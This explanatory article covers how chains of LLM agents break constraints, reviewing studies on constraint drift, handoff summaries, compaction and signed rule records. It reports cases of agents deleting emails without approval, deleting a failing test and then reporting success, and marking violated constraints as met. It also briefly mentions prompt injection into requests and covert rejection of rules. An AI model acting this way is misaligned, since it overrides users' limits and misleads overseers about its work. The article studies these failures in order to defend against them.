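# How chains of AI agents break constraints that every stage accepts

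## How a pipeline can accept a constraint and still break it

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, carries out a task by acting as well as writing text. It may search the web, run code or edit files. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent by its instructions, the record of its conversation so far and its ability to act on its surroundings, for instance through tools. Anthropic, which develops Claude, reports that some of its customers use "agent" to mean a fully autonomous system that works for long periods, while others mean software that follows a predefined workflow.

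Developers often link several agents into a pipeline, where each agent works on what the previous one produced. Each agent's step is a stage, with its own role and instructions. A handoff passes output, instructions or a summary from one stage to the next. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) describes two well-known systems that write software this way. ChatDev imitates a company, with agents in roles such as chief executive, programmer and tester. MetaGPT's agents write requirement documents and system designs before any of them writes code.

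One reason to divide the work is that models make poorer use of information in the middle of a long text, so a smaller task with a shorter text can suit them better. Separate parts can also run at the same time, and a developer can use an expensive model for the hard part and a cheaper one for the rest. Developers also hope that the agents will check one another. *ToMAS* (2026), a benchmark paper on how well agents keep track of what other agents know, lists this cross-checking as a basic premise of multi-agent design, but it also cites evidence that a simpler system generally performs better when cost and computing power are equal. Barrak adds that an early agent's error can pass unnoticed down the chain and spoil the final output, which then gives little clue to where the error began.

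A constraint is a stated condition that the work must meet. If a pipeline is told to write a report on a company's year using only figures from the company's filings, the report is the goal and the limit on sources is the constraint. A pipeline can reach the goal but break the constraint, and the result may still look finished. A plan that exceeds its budget reads as smoothly as one that doesn't, so the error is easier to miss than faulty code, which often fails a test.

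### Endorsing a constraint and applying it

An agent endorses a constraint when it restates the constraint correctly or agrees that it holds. It applies the constraint when it tests its own output against the constraint and changes the output if the test fails. To endorse a constraint, an agent needs only its wording, but to apply it, the agent must also compare its output with whatever evidence the constraint refers to.

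An operator learns little by asking an agent whether it respected a constraint. The agent can answer "yes, every figure has a source" based on the wording of the rule and how the work looks, without opening any of the sources. That answer shows only that the agent can restate the rule, so the operator has to test the output to learn whether the agent applied it.

Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, measured restatement and compliance separately. Seven models each received research briefs with hard constraints and then, over six turns, requests to make their proposals more novel or more rigorous. After each of the first five turns, a separate query asked the model to restate the constraints, with the brief still in view. The final restatements were 97.3% accurate on average, yet many of the finished proposals stretched or broke at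 least one constraint that the model had just restated correctly. With Claude Opus 4.6 as judge, the share of such runs ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama-3.3-70B. With GPT-5.4 as judge, it ranged from 42.1% to 98.7%. The rate depends heavily on the judge, and most of the failures under the Opus judge were stretches rather than outright breaches. The experiment tested single models in conversation, not pipelines, but it shows that accurate restatement is weak evidence of compliance. An operator who asks four agents to restate a constraint has not tested whether any of them complies with it.

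### A financial report in four stages

An invented example makes the problem concrete. An investment firm wants a report on a company's results and builds a pipeline of four agents. A researcher collects figures from the company's filings, an analyst calculates growth rates and margins, a writer turns the results into prose, and a reviewer approves the draft or sends it back. All four receive the same two constraints:

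- every figure must be supported by its source;
- all stages together may spend at most $100.

The sourcing rule is a stage-checkable constraint, meaning that a violation can be detected from one stage's output alone. The researcher's notes contain a figure and a page reference, so anyone can check the figure against the page without knowing what the other agents did.

Before the run, the operator asks each agent to restate the sourcing rule, and all four do so correctly. The researcher then opens the annual report. Page 12 gives revenue of $400 million for last year, $460 million for this year and a target of $500 million for next year. The researcher takes the number from the wrong column and writes: "Revenue this year: $500 million (annual report, p. 12)." The analyst, who receives the note but not the annual report, calculates growth of 25%. The true figure is 15%. The writer opens the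 draft by saying that revenue rose by a quarter. The reviewer finds a page reference beside every figure and approves the draft.

Each later stage acted as if another had made the comparison. The analyst treated the researcher's notes as verified, the writer treated the analyst's results the same way, and the reviewer took the references as a sign that someone had opened the pages. If the operator now asks whether the report follows the sourcing rule, all four agents can say yes with some justification, because the number is on page 12, but none of them checked the report's description of the number against the page's.

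*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar failure in a real forecasting pipeline. In one run, the later stages settled on a confident probability without checking whether the evidence from earlier stages had any substance. The paper links the failure to the pipeline's layout, which had a strict order of stages and no built-in opportunity to check earlier work. The case resembles the reviewer's lapse more than the whole example, because it involves thin evidence rather than a constraint that every agent had accepted.

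The pipeline can break the $100 spending limit even if every agent is careful. Suppose the researcher spends $30 on database access and model calls, the analyst $25, the writer $20 and the reviewer $35. Each agent stays well under $100, so an audit of any one agent's spending finds nothing wrong, but the run has cost $110. The limit is a whole-pipeline constraint, which means that only a test of the combined work can show whether the pipeline met it. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) makes the general point that accidents can arise from interactions among parts that each work as designed, so checks on the parts cannot replace a check on the system. The firm could replace the limit with four stage-checkable limits of $25 each. That would keep the total within $100, but it would also stop the researcher at $25 even when the other agents needed very little.

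### The arithmetic of unchecked stages

Small failure rates add up quickly along a chain. The following numbers are an illustration, not a measurement. Suppose that each of *n* stages introduces a violation with probability *p*, independently of the others, and that nobody checks. A run stays clean only if every stage stays clean, so the share of runs that end in violation is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With four stages and a 10% rate at each, that is

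1 − 0.9^4 = 34.4%.

Now let each stage catch and correct 80% of its own violations. The rate per stage falls from 10% to 2%, and the share of bad runs becomes

1 − 0.98^4 = 7.8%.

The whole improvement comes from agents that apply the constraint. The share of agents that endorse it does not enter the formula at all.

Independence is a strong assumption. With a 10% violation rate at each stage, the share of runs that go wrong can range from 10%, if the violations always fall in the same runs, to 40%, if they never do. With the self-checks, the range is 2% to 8%. Violations in real pipelines probably tend to cluster in the same runs, since the stages often share a model and always share material. *EDGE* (Hou, Pitre and colleagues, 2026) finds that errors in agent runs form cascades. It proposes a link from error A to error B where A tends to come first and B is more common in runs that contain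 A (P(B | A) − P(B | not A) is positive). It then tests candidate links by repairing A, letting the agent's reasoning continue from there, and checking whether B disappears. In the financial report, the false growth rate follows directly from the false revenue figure, rather than arising independently at the 10% rate.

For a given error rate, clustering therefore means fewer bad runs but more errors in each. It also makes having more stages less reassuring. If three later agents each independently caught 80% of the researcher's misread figures, 0.2^3, or 0.8%, would get through, but 20% would get through if all three missed the same figures.

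The formula also leaves out the possibility that a later stage spoils correct work. Barrak calls this "harm", and calls the correction of an earlier stage's mistake "repair". On a set of multiple-choice programming questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro alone answered 99.2% correctly. A simple pipeline of Gemini, then a Claude Sonnet model, then GPT-4o scored 71.7%, which suggests that the later models replaced many right answers with wrong ones. The same three models scored 99.2% when a structured handoff gave each agent a clear record to work from. These rates measure correct answers rather than compliance with a constraint, but a reviewer who changes a well-sourced figure in an attempt to improve it would do the same kind of damage.

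### Where the failure belongs among known failures

The most widely used classification of multi-agent failures comes from Cemri and colleagues. Six experts read about 150 run records, and three annotators then refined the definitions until they agreed closely (a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement). A language model, OpenAI's o1, applied the finished scheme to 1,642 runs from seven systems. The scheme has 14 failure modes in three categories, and the financial report involves all three.

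| Category | Share of failures | Modes that fit the example |
|---|---|---|
| System design issues | about 44% | Disobeying the task specification, including its constraints (11.8%): the report contains an unsupported figure |
| Inter-agent misalignment | about 32% | Proceeding on a wrong assumption instead of asking (6.8%): the analyst and the writer rely on an unverified note |
| Task verification | about 24% | Incomplete verification (8.2%) or incorrect verification (9.1%): the reviewer looks for references and does not open them |

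Cemri and colleagues describe cases that partly resemble the example. A user asked ChatDev for a word game "without having a fixed word bank", but the program it wrote had one. In another run, ChatDev's review passed a chess program because the code compiled, although nobody had tested it against the rules of chess. Many of the verifiers they studied made only superficial checks like this, even when prompted to check thoroughly.

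The percentages do not show how common the failure in the financial report is, because Cemri and colleagues recorded whether a run violated its specification, not whether each agent would have endorsed the constraint it broke. Their runs also used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which developers have since replaced with much stronger ones. The taxonomy is more useful here because it shows that one false figure can be given design, misalignment and verification labels at once, so the label alone does not establish why the constraint failed.

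Other causes could leave the same false figure in the report. In collusion, agents cooperate towards an end that the operator would not accept. For example, the researcher and the reviewer might agree in their messages to let weak figures through. In an attack, an outsider causes the violation, perhaps by hiding an instruction in a web page that the researcher reads. An agent may also reject the constraint, either openly or by agreeing to it and then working against it. Covert rejection is the hardest of these to rule out, because the agent would restate the rule just as an agent that accepted it would. An investigator would have to look for signs of rejection in the agent's reasoning, or for violations that consistently serve some other end.

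A team of agents can go wrong without hostile instructions or a disloyal agent. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) built teams in which every agent ran on the same safety-trained model, with a shared goal and no adversarial roles. Most of the teams still did worse on safety goals than one agent working alone. The paper cites a taxonomy by Hammond and colleagues (2025) that divides multi-agent failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. The failure in the financial report is closest to miscoordination. This affects the remedy, because filters against hostile instructions would not have caught the researcher's mistake, and there is no disloyal agent to remove.

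Researchers have offered three explanations for failures of this kind, and the run above is compatible with all of them. One is that the constraint loses its force between stages. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) calls this constraint drift. In this run, "support every figure" may have reached the reviewer as "give every figure a reference". Another is that models do not apply constraints they know to their own output, so the researcher could recite the sourcing rule and still never check the $500 million against it. The third is diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent leaves to another a problem it would have dealt with if working alone.

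## The view that constraints are lost between stages

A later stage usually sees only what an earlier stage passes on. If the handoff omits or softens a constraint, the next agent can follow its instructions faithfully and still break the original constraint. On this view, the failure happens in the handoff, so making each agent more obedient would do little good.

Li and colleagues make the fullest case for the view in their paper on constraint drift. They argue that a constraint has operational force when four conditions hold:

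- the constraint is available at the point of action;
- it is attached to the authority under which the agent acts;
- a check can compare it with what the action really does;
- an investigator can later reconstruct why the system allowed the action.

Drift begins when any of these conditions weakens, even if the constraint's wording survives in a prompt or a final explanation. Constraints on language-model agents are especially vulnerable to drift because most of them are sentences, which a model can shorten, reinterpret or explain away. By this definition, the sourcing rule in the financial report lost its force at the analyst's stage, where there was no annual report to check against, even though the rule's wording was intact.

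### Five modes of drift

Li and colleagues take most of their examples from coding agents, which read and edit the files of a software project and run commands. They name five modes of drift, one for each kind of place where a system has to preserve a constraint.

| Mode | Where it arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Memory drift | Summaries and stored notes | "Do not delete outside auth" becomes "clean up irrelevant files" |
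| Authority drift | Delegation | Permission to inspect files turns into permission to edit the production configuration |
| Information-flow drift | Messages, shared memory, calls to tools | A secret access key ends up in an internal message |
| Accountability drift | Logs and audits | The log records a deletion but no evidence that anyone authorised it |
| Utility-induced drift | Pressure to complete the task | An agent deletes a failing test and then reports success |

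In the first example, "auth" is the folder that holds the login code. The summary describes the job but leaves out the boundary set by the original instruction, so an agent that reads only the summary cannot know that the folder mattered. The modes can also overlap or cause one another, as when a note omits a secrecy rule and a later agent puts the secret in a message.

Loss in transmission explains memory drift and authority drift well but utility-induced drift poorly, because the agent that deletes the test may still be able to see the rule against deleting it.

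Li and colleagues tested part of their framework on AgentLeak, a set of recorded runs in which teams of agents handle private data in healthcare, finance, law and business. They replayed 4,979 runs under three conditions and measured the share that exposed forbidden information in each channel.

| Condition | Final output | Messages between agents | Shared memory | Any channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
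| No defence | 27.2% | 68.8% | 46.7% | 68.9% |
| Filter on the final output | 2.9% | 68.8% | 46.7% | 68.8% |
| Check on every transfer | 2.9% | 3.3% | 2.7% | 5.7% |

The filter made the final answers look safe, but more than two thirds of the runs still leaked internally. Checking every transfer removed most of the leaks, both internal and in the final answers. In a follow-up search for redaction policies, the strictest policy exposed nothing but also removed every permitted field from the final output. A more balanced policy kept all the permitted fields and left forbidden exposure at 1.7%.

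These figures come from replaying old recordings, so no agent had to continue without the text that the check removed. The replay also did not test delegation or task pressure. More importantly for the transmission view, it counted leaks by channel and did not distinguish agents that had lost the disclosure rule from agents that still had it but ignored it. The replay is good evidence that a violation can occur even when the final answer is clean, but it is weaker evidence about the cause.

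### Summaries that keep the fact and drop its limit

*Your Agents Are Playing Telephone*, a blog post from the open-source project Haytham, describes the kind of loss developers run into. The brief was for an invite-only marketplace for furniture restorers, with at most 500 sellers at launch. The 500-seller limit appeared in the third paragraph of one agent's output but was gone by the planning stage. Nobody noticed, because the result still looked complete. The post gives no counts, so it can only illustrate the problem, but controlled experiments have found a similar pattern.

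For *Facts Without Rules*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) wrote 36 scenarios in which one agent summarises a conversation for another. Each conversation mixes facts that the next agent needs with sensitive details and limits on how those details may be used. For example, a person has an appointment with an immigration lawyer, and the meeting coordinator must not hear about it. A language model scored how well each limit and each useful fact survived in the summary: 1 if preserved, 0.75 if paraphrased, 0.35 if weakened and 0 if absent.

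Very short summaries lost many of the limits but almost none of the facts. In ordinary handoffs by GPT-5-mini, the average score was 0.954 for limits and 0.994 for facts. When the summary had to fit into 25 words, the score for limits fell to 0.690, while the score for facts was 0.997. DeepSeek-R1-32B fell from 0.880 to 0.580 on limits, again with almost no loss of facts. Across the three main models, the 25-word summaries entirely omitted between 25% and 39% of the limits and none of the facts. Twenty-five words is a very tight restriction, however, and at 40 words GPT-5-mini still scored 0.919 on limits.

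Wang and colleagues tested whether limits disappear because models treat them as less important than facts. Relabelling the same text from "context" to "instructions" moved the score by only about 0.07 in either direction, so they don't claim to know the cause.

Another experiment tested what the next agent does when a limit is missing, varying only the sensitive fact and its limit while holding the rest of the handoff constant. When the fact arrived without its limit, the receiving agent disclosed it in 48 of 48 tests with GPT-5-mini and in 37 of 48 with DeepSeek. With an explicit limit attached, the counts were 2 and 1. This is the best causal evidence for the transmission view, since removing one sentence made disclosure common instead of rare.

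A weak limit worked little better than no limit. In a related test, "use discretion" still led to 35 disclosures out of 48 with GPT-5-mini and 24 with DeepSeek, while "please consider not disclosing" reduced them to 6 and 5. A summariser that softens a rule can therefore cause most of the harm that deleting it would.

The losses grew over three handoffs when each agent recalled only part of the earlier record. Between the first handoff and the third, the score for limits fell by 0.381 with GPT-5-mini and 0.277 with DeepSeek. When agents received the full record, the decline was small enough to be due to chance. Final disclosures did not rise steadily along the chain, because later summaries sometimes dropped the secret along with the rule protecting it, which avoided a leak only by luck.

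### When the rule arrives but the fact does not

A constraint can also reach every stage intact and still not be applied, because the agents lack the facts that call for it. In *Governance at the Boundary*, Li and Wang (2026) had agents perform the customer checks that banks use against money laundering. Every agent had the bank's full policy manual in its prompt, but the handoffs lost the facts that trigger the rules, such as the existence of a hidden owner whom the bank must screen.

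With Qwen2.5-32B, a three-stage pipeline lost 9 of 16 such facts when they had to cross two handoffs, and a lead agent with subagents lost 22 of 26. The stronger gpt-4.1-mini lost 1 of 30 in the pipeline and 1 of 18 with subagents. A single agent lost none because it has no handoffs. Some of the missing facts would have cleared the customer, and without them the last agent could escalate a case that it should have approved. The agent that broke the policy was often not the one that had dropped the fact.

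The counts are small, and only 8 of 596 runs met the benchmark's full standard of success, so the study provides little evidence about competent systems. But its explanation fits the financial report better than a missing rule would, because the researcher's note left out that the $500 million was a target.

### Loss inside one agent's memory

A single long-running agent faces the same problem. When its record approaches the maximum length the model can read, software replaces the record with a summary, a step known as compaction. The agent then continues from the summary, much as a new stage continues from a handoff.

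*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from an incident in February 2026, when a user reported that her assistant had deleted emails although she had told it to confirm before acting. The researchers asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion and told it, "don't act until I tell you to." In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had dropped the constraint. When the researchers restated the constraint in the first message after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell to 13.

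In a larger set of tests, the summarising methods kept 17% of such constraints on average. They kept many more from short records, up to about 90% in one dataset when the records were a tenth of the usual length. Of 126 constraints taken from real software issues, no method kept more than 28.6%.

The proposed repair uses a small model to read each user message and copy any constraint into a separate list, which the software attaches to every summary. This preserved 90% to 95% of the constraints. Compliance rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96% on questions that offered one compliant and one non-compliant answer. Such questions are an easier test than a long task, and the sessions involved single agents rather than pipelines. Still, the result shows that much of the loss is avoidable if constraints don't have to share the summary's limited space.

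### The constraint as a signed record

Li and colleagues propose a stricter version of the same idea, which they call Constraint State Governance. Each safety-critical constraint becomes a record that software maintains outside the agents' conversation:

ρ = Sign(*k*, H(*c*), pred, scope, priority, ttl, *ν*).

Here *k* identifies the rule and H(*c*) is a hash of its wording, a short fingerprint that changes if the wording changes. "Pred" is a test that a program can run, "scope" states where the rule applies, and "priority" settles conflicts with other rules. The last two entries give the expiry time and the version. The signature lets any later stage detect an altered record.

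The system also keeps a current account of all active rules, each agent's permissions, the remaining budgets, the labels on sensitive material and any withdrawn permissions. Before a critical action, such as deleting a file or sending data outside, a program runs an admission check:

1. The agent submits the proposed action with its permission, its evidence and its reference to the current account.
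2. The program works out the action's effects: what it would read, write, delete or disclose.
3. It rejects an out-of-date reference, so a handoff that omitted a new rule cannot authorise the action.
4. It confirms that the agent holds a valid permission and that the effects stay within it.
5. It checks that no labelled material would cross a forbidden channel and that the action fits the budget.
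6. It runs the test for every active rule and examines the evidence.
7. It executes the action if everything passes and blocks it otherwise. In both cases it adds a log entry whose hash depends on the earlier entries, which exposes later tampering.

Suppose a user asks a team of coding agents to repair a login fault without deleting tests or sending private code outside. The agent that writes the repair may change files only in the login folder. Its edit to the login file passes the check when a failing login test supports it. A query that contains private code fails at step 5, and a command that deletes the login test fails at step 6. The permission and the checks apply whether or not an agent remembers the rules.

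The same mechanism would work for the $100 limit in the financial report. After the first three agents had spent $75, the shared budget would have $25 left, and the program would block the reviewer from spending $35. The sourcing rule is harder to enforce. A test that only checks for a page reference would pass the false revenue figure. To catch the error, the test would have to compare the description of the number with the column on page 12.

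Li and colleagues can guarantee that every critical action taken had passed the check under the current rules. To do so, they assume that nobody can forge a signature or find two texts with the same hash, that every critical action goes through the check, and that no test passes an action that breaks its rule. The cryptographic assumptions are standard, so most of the risk lies in the other two. A tool with an unnoticed side effect can escape the check, and a poor test can let a violation through with a valid signature. Li and colleagues accept that programs will sometimes misjudge an action's effects, and they advise sending uncertain cases to a sandbox or a person. They also accept that an instruction such as "be careful with this data" may never become a test.

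### What signing adds

*Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar design. A lead agent read a request, two workers each proposed part of the answer, and a merging agent made the final decision. The requests were synthetic, with rules such as "if the security review is on, the vendor's network access must be off", so a program could score every decision exactly.

In the simpler versions, the lead agent passed on the requirements as free text or a structured list. In the others, it copied each requirement word for word and added a test. Code then ran the tests on the final decision, allowed one attempt at repair, and refused to act if the decision still failed. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B. Almost all the runs missing from the first two columns ended in refusals.

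| Handoff | No attack: broke a requirement | No attack: met every requirement | Altered in transit: broke a requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 62.5% | 37.5% | 91.7% |
| Structured list | 56.2% | 43.8% | 91.7% |
| Unsigned list with tests | 14.6% | 47.9% | 79.2% |
| Signed list with tests | 14.6% | 43.8% | 0.0% |
| Signed list with tests, requirements supplied correctly | 0.0% | 60.4% | 0.0% |

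Without an attack, the signature made no difference to safety. The tests improved safety, mostly through refusals rather than better decisions. The signature helped when someone rewrote a requirement between stages, because with an unsigned list the program enforced the forged rule. Even then, the signed system protected the user by refusing to act, which it did in 97.9% of the altered runs.

The other two main models did not show this benefit when there was no attack. With gpt-oss-20b, 2.8% of decisions broke a requirement after a structured handoff and 11.1% after a signed one. With gemma-4-12b, the figures were 8.3% and 16.7%. Chen and colleagues did not test these differences for significance, but they trace the gpt-oss-20b result to errors in the lead agent's list, which the program then enforced.

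A signature shows that a list has not changed since it was signed, but not that the list matched the request in the first place. Chen and colleagues tested this by adding one hostile line to the request before the lead agent read it. With signed lists, the share of decisions that broke a requirement rose from 14.6% to 37.5% for Qwen3-8B, from 11.1% to 63.9% for gpt-oss-20b and from 16.7% to 97.2% for gemma-4-12b. In each of these failures, the list was already wrong when the code signed it. Further checks before signing blocked all of these failures but also refused between 11% and 46% of harmless requests. The checks used word lists based partly on the attack's phrasing, so a less predictable attack could get past them.

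A signature also does not show that an agent followed the list. In the last row of the table, the merging agent received the correct requirements, yet 39.6% of the runs without an attack ended in refusal. In those runs, the agent still proposed an unacceptable decision after the program had flagged the requirements the agent had broken. The handoff did not cause these refusals, but Qwen3-8B is a small model and may have failed to find a valid combination.

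Where the authoritative record is kept also matters. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared two defences on a new set of 600 office tasks in which the user asks for some actions and withholds permission for others, such as drafting a referral letter without faxing it. The first defence checked every pending action against the user's original request. It reduced unauthorised actions in all six model configurations and lowered task completion by 1.6 percentage points overall. The second carried a policy down the chain of delegation, where each step could narrow it but not widen it. It blocked up to 54.5% of required calls and lowered completion by up to 36.3 points. One likely reason is that a mistaken restriction stays in force at every later step. These results favour the part of Li and colleagues' proposal that checks against a central record over the part that passes permissions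 from agent to agent.

### Constraints that survive and still fail

The main objection to the transmission view is that agents also break constraints they can recite word for word, as Kruthof's single models did. The studies of lost constraints contain similar cases. When *Facts Without Rules* removed the handoff and gave one agent the full conversation with its limits, GPT-5-mini still disclosed the secret in 20 of 48 tests and DeepSeek in 11. Both did worse than agents that had received a handoff with an explicit limit. In the inbox experiment, 13 sessions ended in deletions even though the user had just repeated the constraint.

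Defenders of the view can reply that a rule can be present in the text without having operational force. If a rule sits in the prompt and nothing compares it with the action, it fails the third of Li and colleagues' conditions, so its violation counts as drift too. This reply is consistent with their definition, but it threatens to make the view untestable, because a missing constraint and a constraint that was present but broken would both confirm it. Drift also can't explain a violation if the violation is the only evidence that the rule had lost its force.

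The view can be tested as a narrower claim that a handoff removed or weakened the constraint, or a fact it depends on, and that restoring the missing text would have prevented the violation. Testing this requires measuring the loss separately from the outcome. Xu and colleagues take a step in this direction by classifying a run as a "near miss" when the constraint has been lost or weakened but no violation has followed. However, their judge, a language model, reads the whole run, so a visible violation could make it more likely to report a loss. A judge that saw only the handoffs would give a cleaner measurement.

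The inbox experiment gives a rough estimate of how much the narrow version explains. The summary kept the constraint in 25 sessions, 2 of which (8%) ended in deletions. It dropped the constraint in the other 75, 28 of which (37%) ended in deletions. Restating the constraint prevented a little over half of the deletions overall. Some of the remaining 13 sessions may still reflect a bad summary, since in at least one session compaction had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to carrying them out, which repeating the constraint would not correct. But the narrow version does not cover an agent that has the rule, the relevant facts and an accurate account of its task, and breaks the rule anyway. For the same reason, it would not cover most of what Li and colleagues call utility-induced drift.

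## The view that models do not apply known constraints to their own output

In the financial report, the researcher had the sourcing rule in its prompt and the annual report open when it copied the wrong figure. No handoff had happened yet, so a lost constraint cannot explain the mistake. A second explanation is that a single model can fail to check its own work against a known constraint. A pipeline of such models would repeat the fault at every stage, and passing the rule along more faithfully would not help much.

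Most of the evidence comes from experiments without a pipeline. Some models break rules that they can repeat when asked. Many correct a mistake in a user's message but leave the same mistake in their own reply, so they can't simply lack the knowledge. Even agents that test their own work wrongly approve much of it.

### Reciting a constraint while breaking it

The most direct support comes from Kruthof's comparison of restatement with compliance. His benchmark, DriftBench, has 38 research briefs from 24 scientific fields, each with five to eight hard constraints and a few banned moves. Seven models worked on the briefs under four conditions:

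- a single answer;
- six turns in which the user only wrote "Continue.";
- six turns of pressure, with requests such as "Make it more novel" and "Add one more component";
- the same six turns plus two more in which the model had to go back over the brief.

A judge model scored each final proposal from 0 to 4 on how well it kept to the hard constraints. Kruthof counts a run under pressure as "knows but violates" if the model's last restatement was at least 80% accurate and its proposal scored below 4. Every restatement that fitted within the length limit passed the 80% mark, so in practice the "knows but violates" rate is the share of proposals that stretched or broke at least one constraint.

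| Model | Knows but violates (Opus 4.6 as judge) | Knows but violates (GPT-5.4 as judge) | Single constraints not met (Opus 4.6 as judge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9% | 42.1% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.8% | 68.4% | 2.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0% | 80.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 55.4% | 95.9% | 7.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0% | 98.7% | 6.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76.3% | 96.1% | 7.6% |
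| Llama-3.3-70B | 93.4% | 96.1% | 15.2% |

GPT-5.4 had the lowest rate under both judges. The Opus judge gave it an average score only 0.01 lower under pressure than for a single answer, although its proposals also became more complex. All seven models received identical prompts, so the failure is common but not inevitable.

The rates are uncertain. When the Opus judge checked each constraint separately, it marked 6.2% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's as unmet. Each brief has five to eight constraints, so at most about half of the runs could have an unmet one, yet the same judge gave 75.0% of the runs an overall score below 4. Human raters found more than twice as many unmet constraints as the item-by-item judge did on the same proposals.

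The evidence that pressure has an effect is stronger than the evidence for how large the effect is. Both judges scored proposals written under pressure about a third of a point lower than single answers. The human raters, who did not know which model or condition had produced each text, found an outright violation in 7.7% of single answers and 36.6% of proposals written under pressure.

Forgetting can't explain the decline in compliance. The longest conversation filled only 6.3% of the model's context window, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's share of non-compliant proposals had already risen from 42.1% after the first turn to 78.9% after the second. Reviewing the brief reduced the non-compliance rate from 55.4% to 36.0% for Qwen3-235B but only from 93.4% to 92.1% for Llama-3.3-70B. If constraint drift between turns were the whole cause, the reminder should have worked for both models.

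The models' own checklists were useless for detecting violations. Kruthof's prompts asked each model to finish by listing the constraints and stating whether the proposal met them. The judge found 282 cases in which the five commercial models stretched or broke a constraint. The models listed the constraint in 229 of these cases, marked it as met in 223 and flagged a problem in none.

Kruthof does not claim to know the mechanism. A request to "add one more component" can also conflict with a limit in the brief, and a model may take the newer instruction as permission to exceed that limit. The model would then be deciding which instruction to follow rather than failing to check its output. A reviewer in a pipeline could create similar pressure by repeatedly asking for stronger drafts, but the experiment used single models and did not test this.

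### The self-correction blind spot

A model may leave its own mistake uncorrected because it can't recognise the mistake or because it doesn't apply what it knows. To distinguish these explanations, Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, gave models the same wrong answer in two places. In one version, Tsui wrote the beginning of the model's reply, including the wrong answer, and let the model continue. In the other, Tsui put the wrong answer in the user's message. When asked for 1 + 1, one model ended its turn if its own reply already contained "The answer is 3", but explained that the answer was 2 if the same sentence was in the user's message.

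Tsui measures the blind spot as the share of a model's success at correcting errors that disappears when the error is in its own reply:

*B* = 1 − P(correct answer | error in the model's reply) / P(correct answer | error in the user's message).

If a model recovers from 80% of errors in a user's message and from 20% of the same errors in its own reply, *B* is 1 − 0.2/0.8, or 75%. *B* is 0 if the model does equally well on both, and negative if it does better on its own errors.

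Across 14 open models not specially trained to reason, the average blind spot was 64.5%. The questions ranged from trivial ones to multi-step mathematics, so their difficulty does not explain it. Tsui also found an average blind spot of 62.8% on tasks outside mathematics, such as logical deduction, and blind spots of 52.5% in Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% in Claude Sonnet 4.

When Tsui added "Wait" after the wrong answer, the blind spot shrank by 89.3% on average, with no further training. Qwen3-14B recovered from 11.7% of the errors in its replies with its reasoning mode off. Adding "Wait" raised this to 86.8%, about the same as the 84.3% it achieved with reasoning mode on. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, had small or negative blind spots.

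Tsui planted these errors, however, and he warns that 64.5% is not an estimate of how often models fail to correct themselves in actual use. He also tested errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected. When he put those errors in a user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models had the knowledge needed to catch that small share, but the test cannot show whether they missed the rest because they lacked the knowledge or because they failed to use it.

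The two placements differ in the text's role in the conversation, as well as in whose text contains the error. A user's message calls for a response, whereas a finished answer is a natural place to stop. Tsui therefore attributes the blind spot to that role and does not claim that models recognise their own writing.

### Where the blind spot comes from

Tsui traces the blind spot to training examples. He counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait", "But" and "Hmm", in eight training datasets. The median example contained none in five ordinary datasets, but 30 and 170 in two large ones generated by reasoning models. People who write or rate model answers prefer polished ones, so the answers used for training rarely include a mistake followed by its correction.

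To test this cause, Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections, which reduced the model's blind spot by 76.0%. On the hardest set of problems, however, the trained model recovered from only 29.5% of errors in the user's message and 23.2% of those in its own reply. A model can therefore have a small blind spot because it misses the user's errors about as often as its own.

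Tsui also looked inside two small models for a signal of whose turn the error was in. He recorded the model's internal state *h* at the last word of each error and averaged the difference between the two placements:

*d* = (1/*N*) Σ (*h*(own reply) − *h*(user's message)).

Subtracting a multiple of *d* while the model processed errors in its own replies made it correct more of them, and a random change of the same size generally did not. Adding "Wait" barely moved the internal state along *d*, so it must work in another way. The effect of subtracting *d* is causal evidence that the role of a text affects whether a model corrects it, but only for two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

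A more ambitious explanation comes from Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*. They treat an error as a disturbance in the model's internal state and ask whether it grows or fades as the model writes. If *J*ₜ describes how a small change in the state at one step affects the next, the product of these terms over *T* steps, *F*, describes the effect over the whole passage. The spectral radius of *F*, written *ρ*, is the size of its largest eigenvalue. Petrova and Vejsiu claim that a blind spot exists exactly when *ρ* is at least 1, so that the disturbance does not fade. They also claim that a word such as "Wait" triggers correction when its effect on the internal state, *κ*, exceeds

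*κ\** = (1 − *ρ*)/(1 + *ρ*).

The formula fails for the models the theory is meant to explain. If *ρ* is 1 or more, *κ\** is zero or negative, so any word should trigger correction. Petrova and Vejsiu concede that the threshold is "vacuous" in this case. They explain the success of "Wait" by using *ρ* = 0.95, which gives a threshold of about 0.026, but by their own theorem a model with that value has no blind spot. The proof also starts by requiring *κ* to be below the threshold and ends by requiring it to be above.

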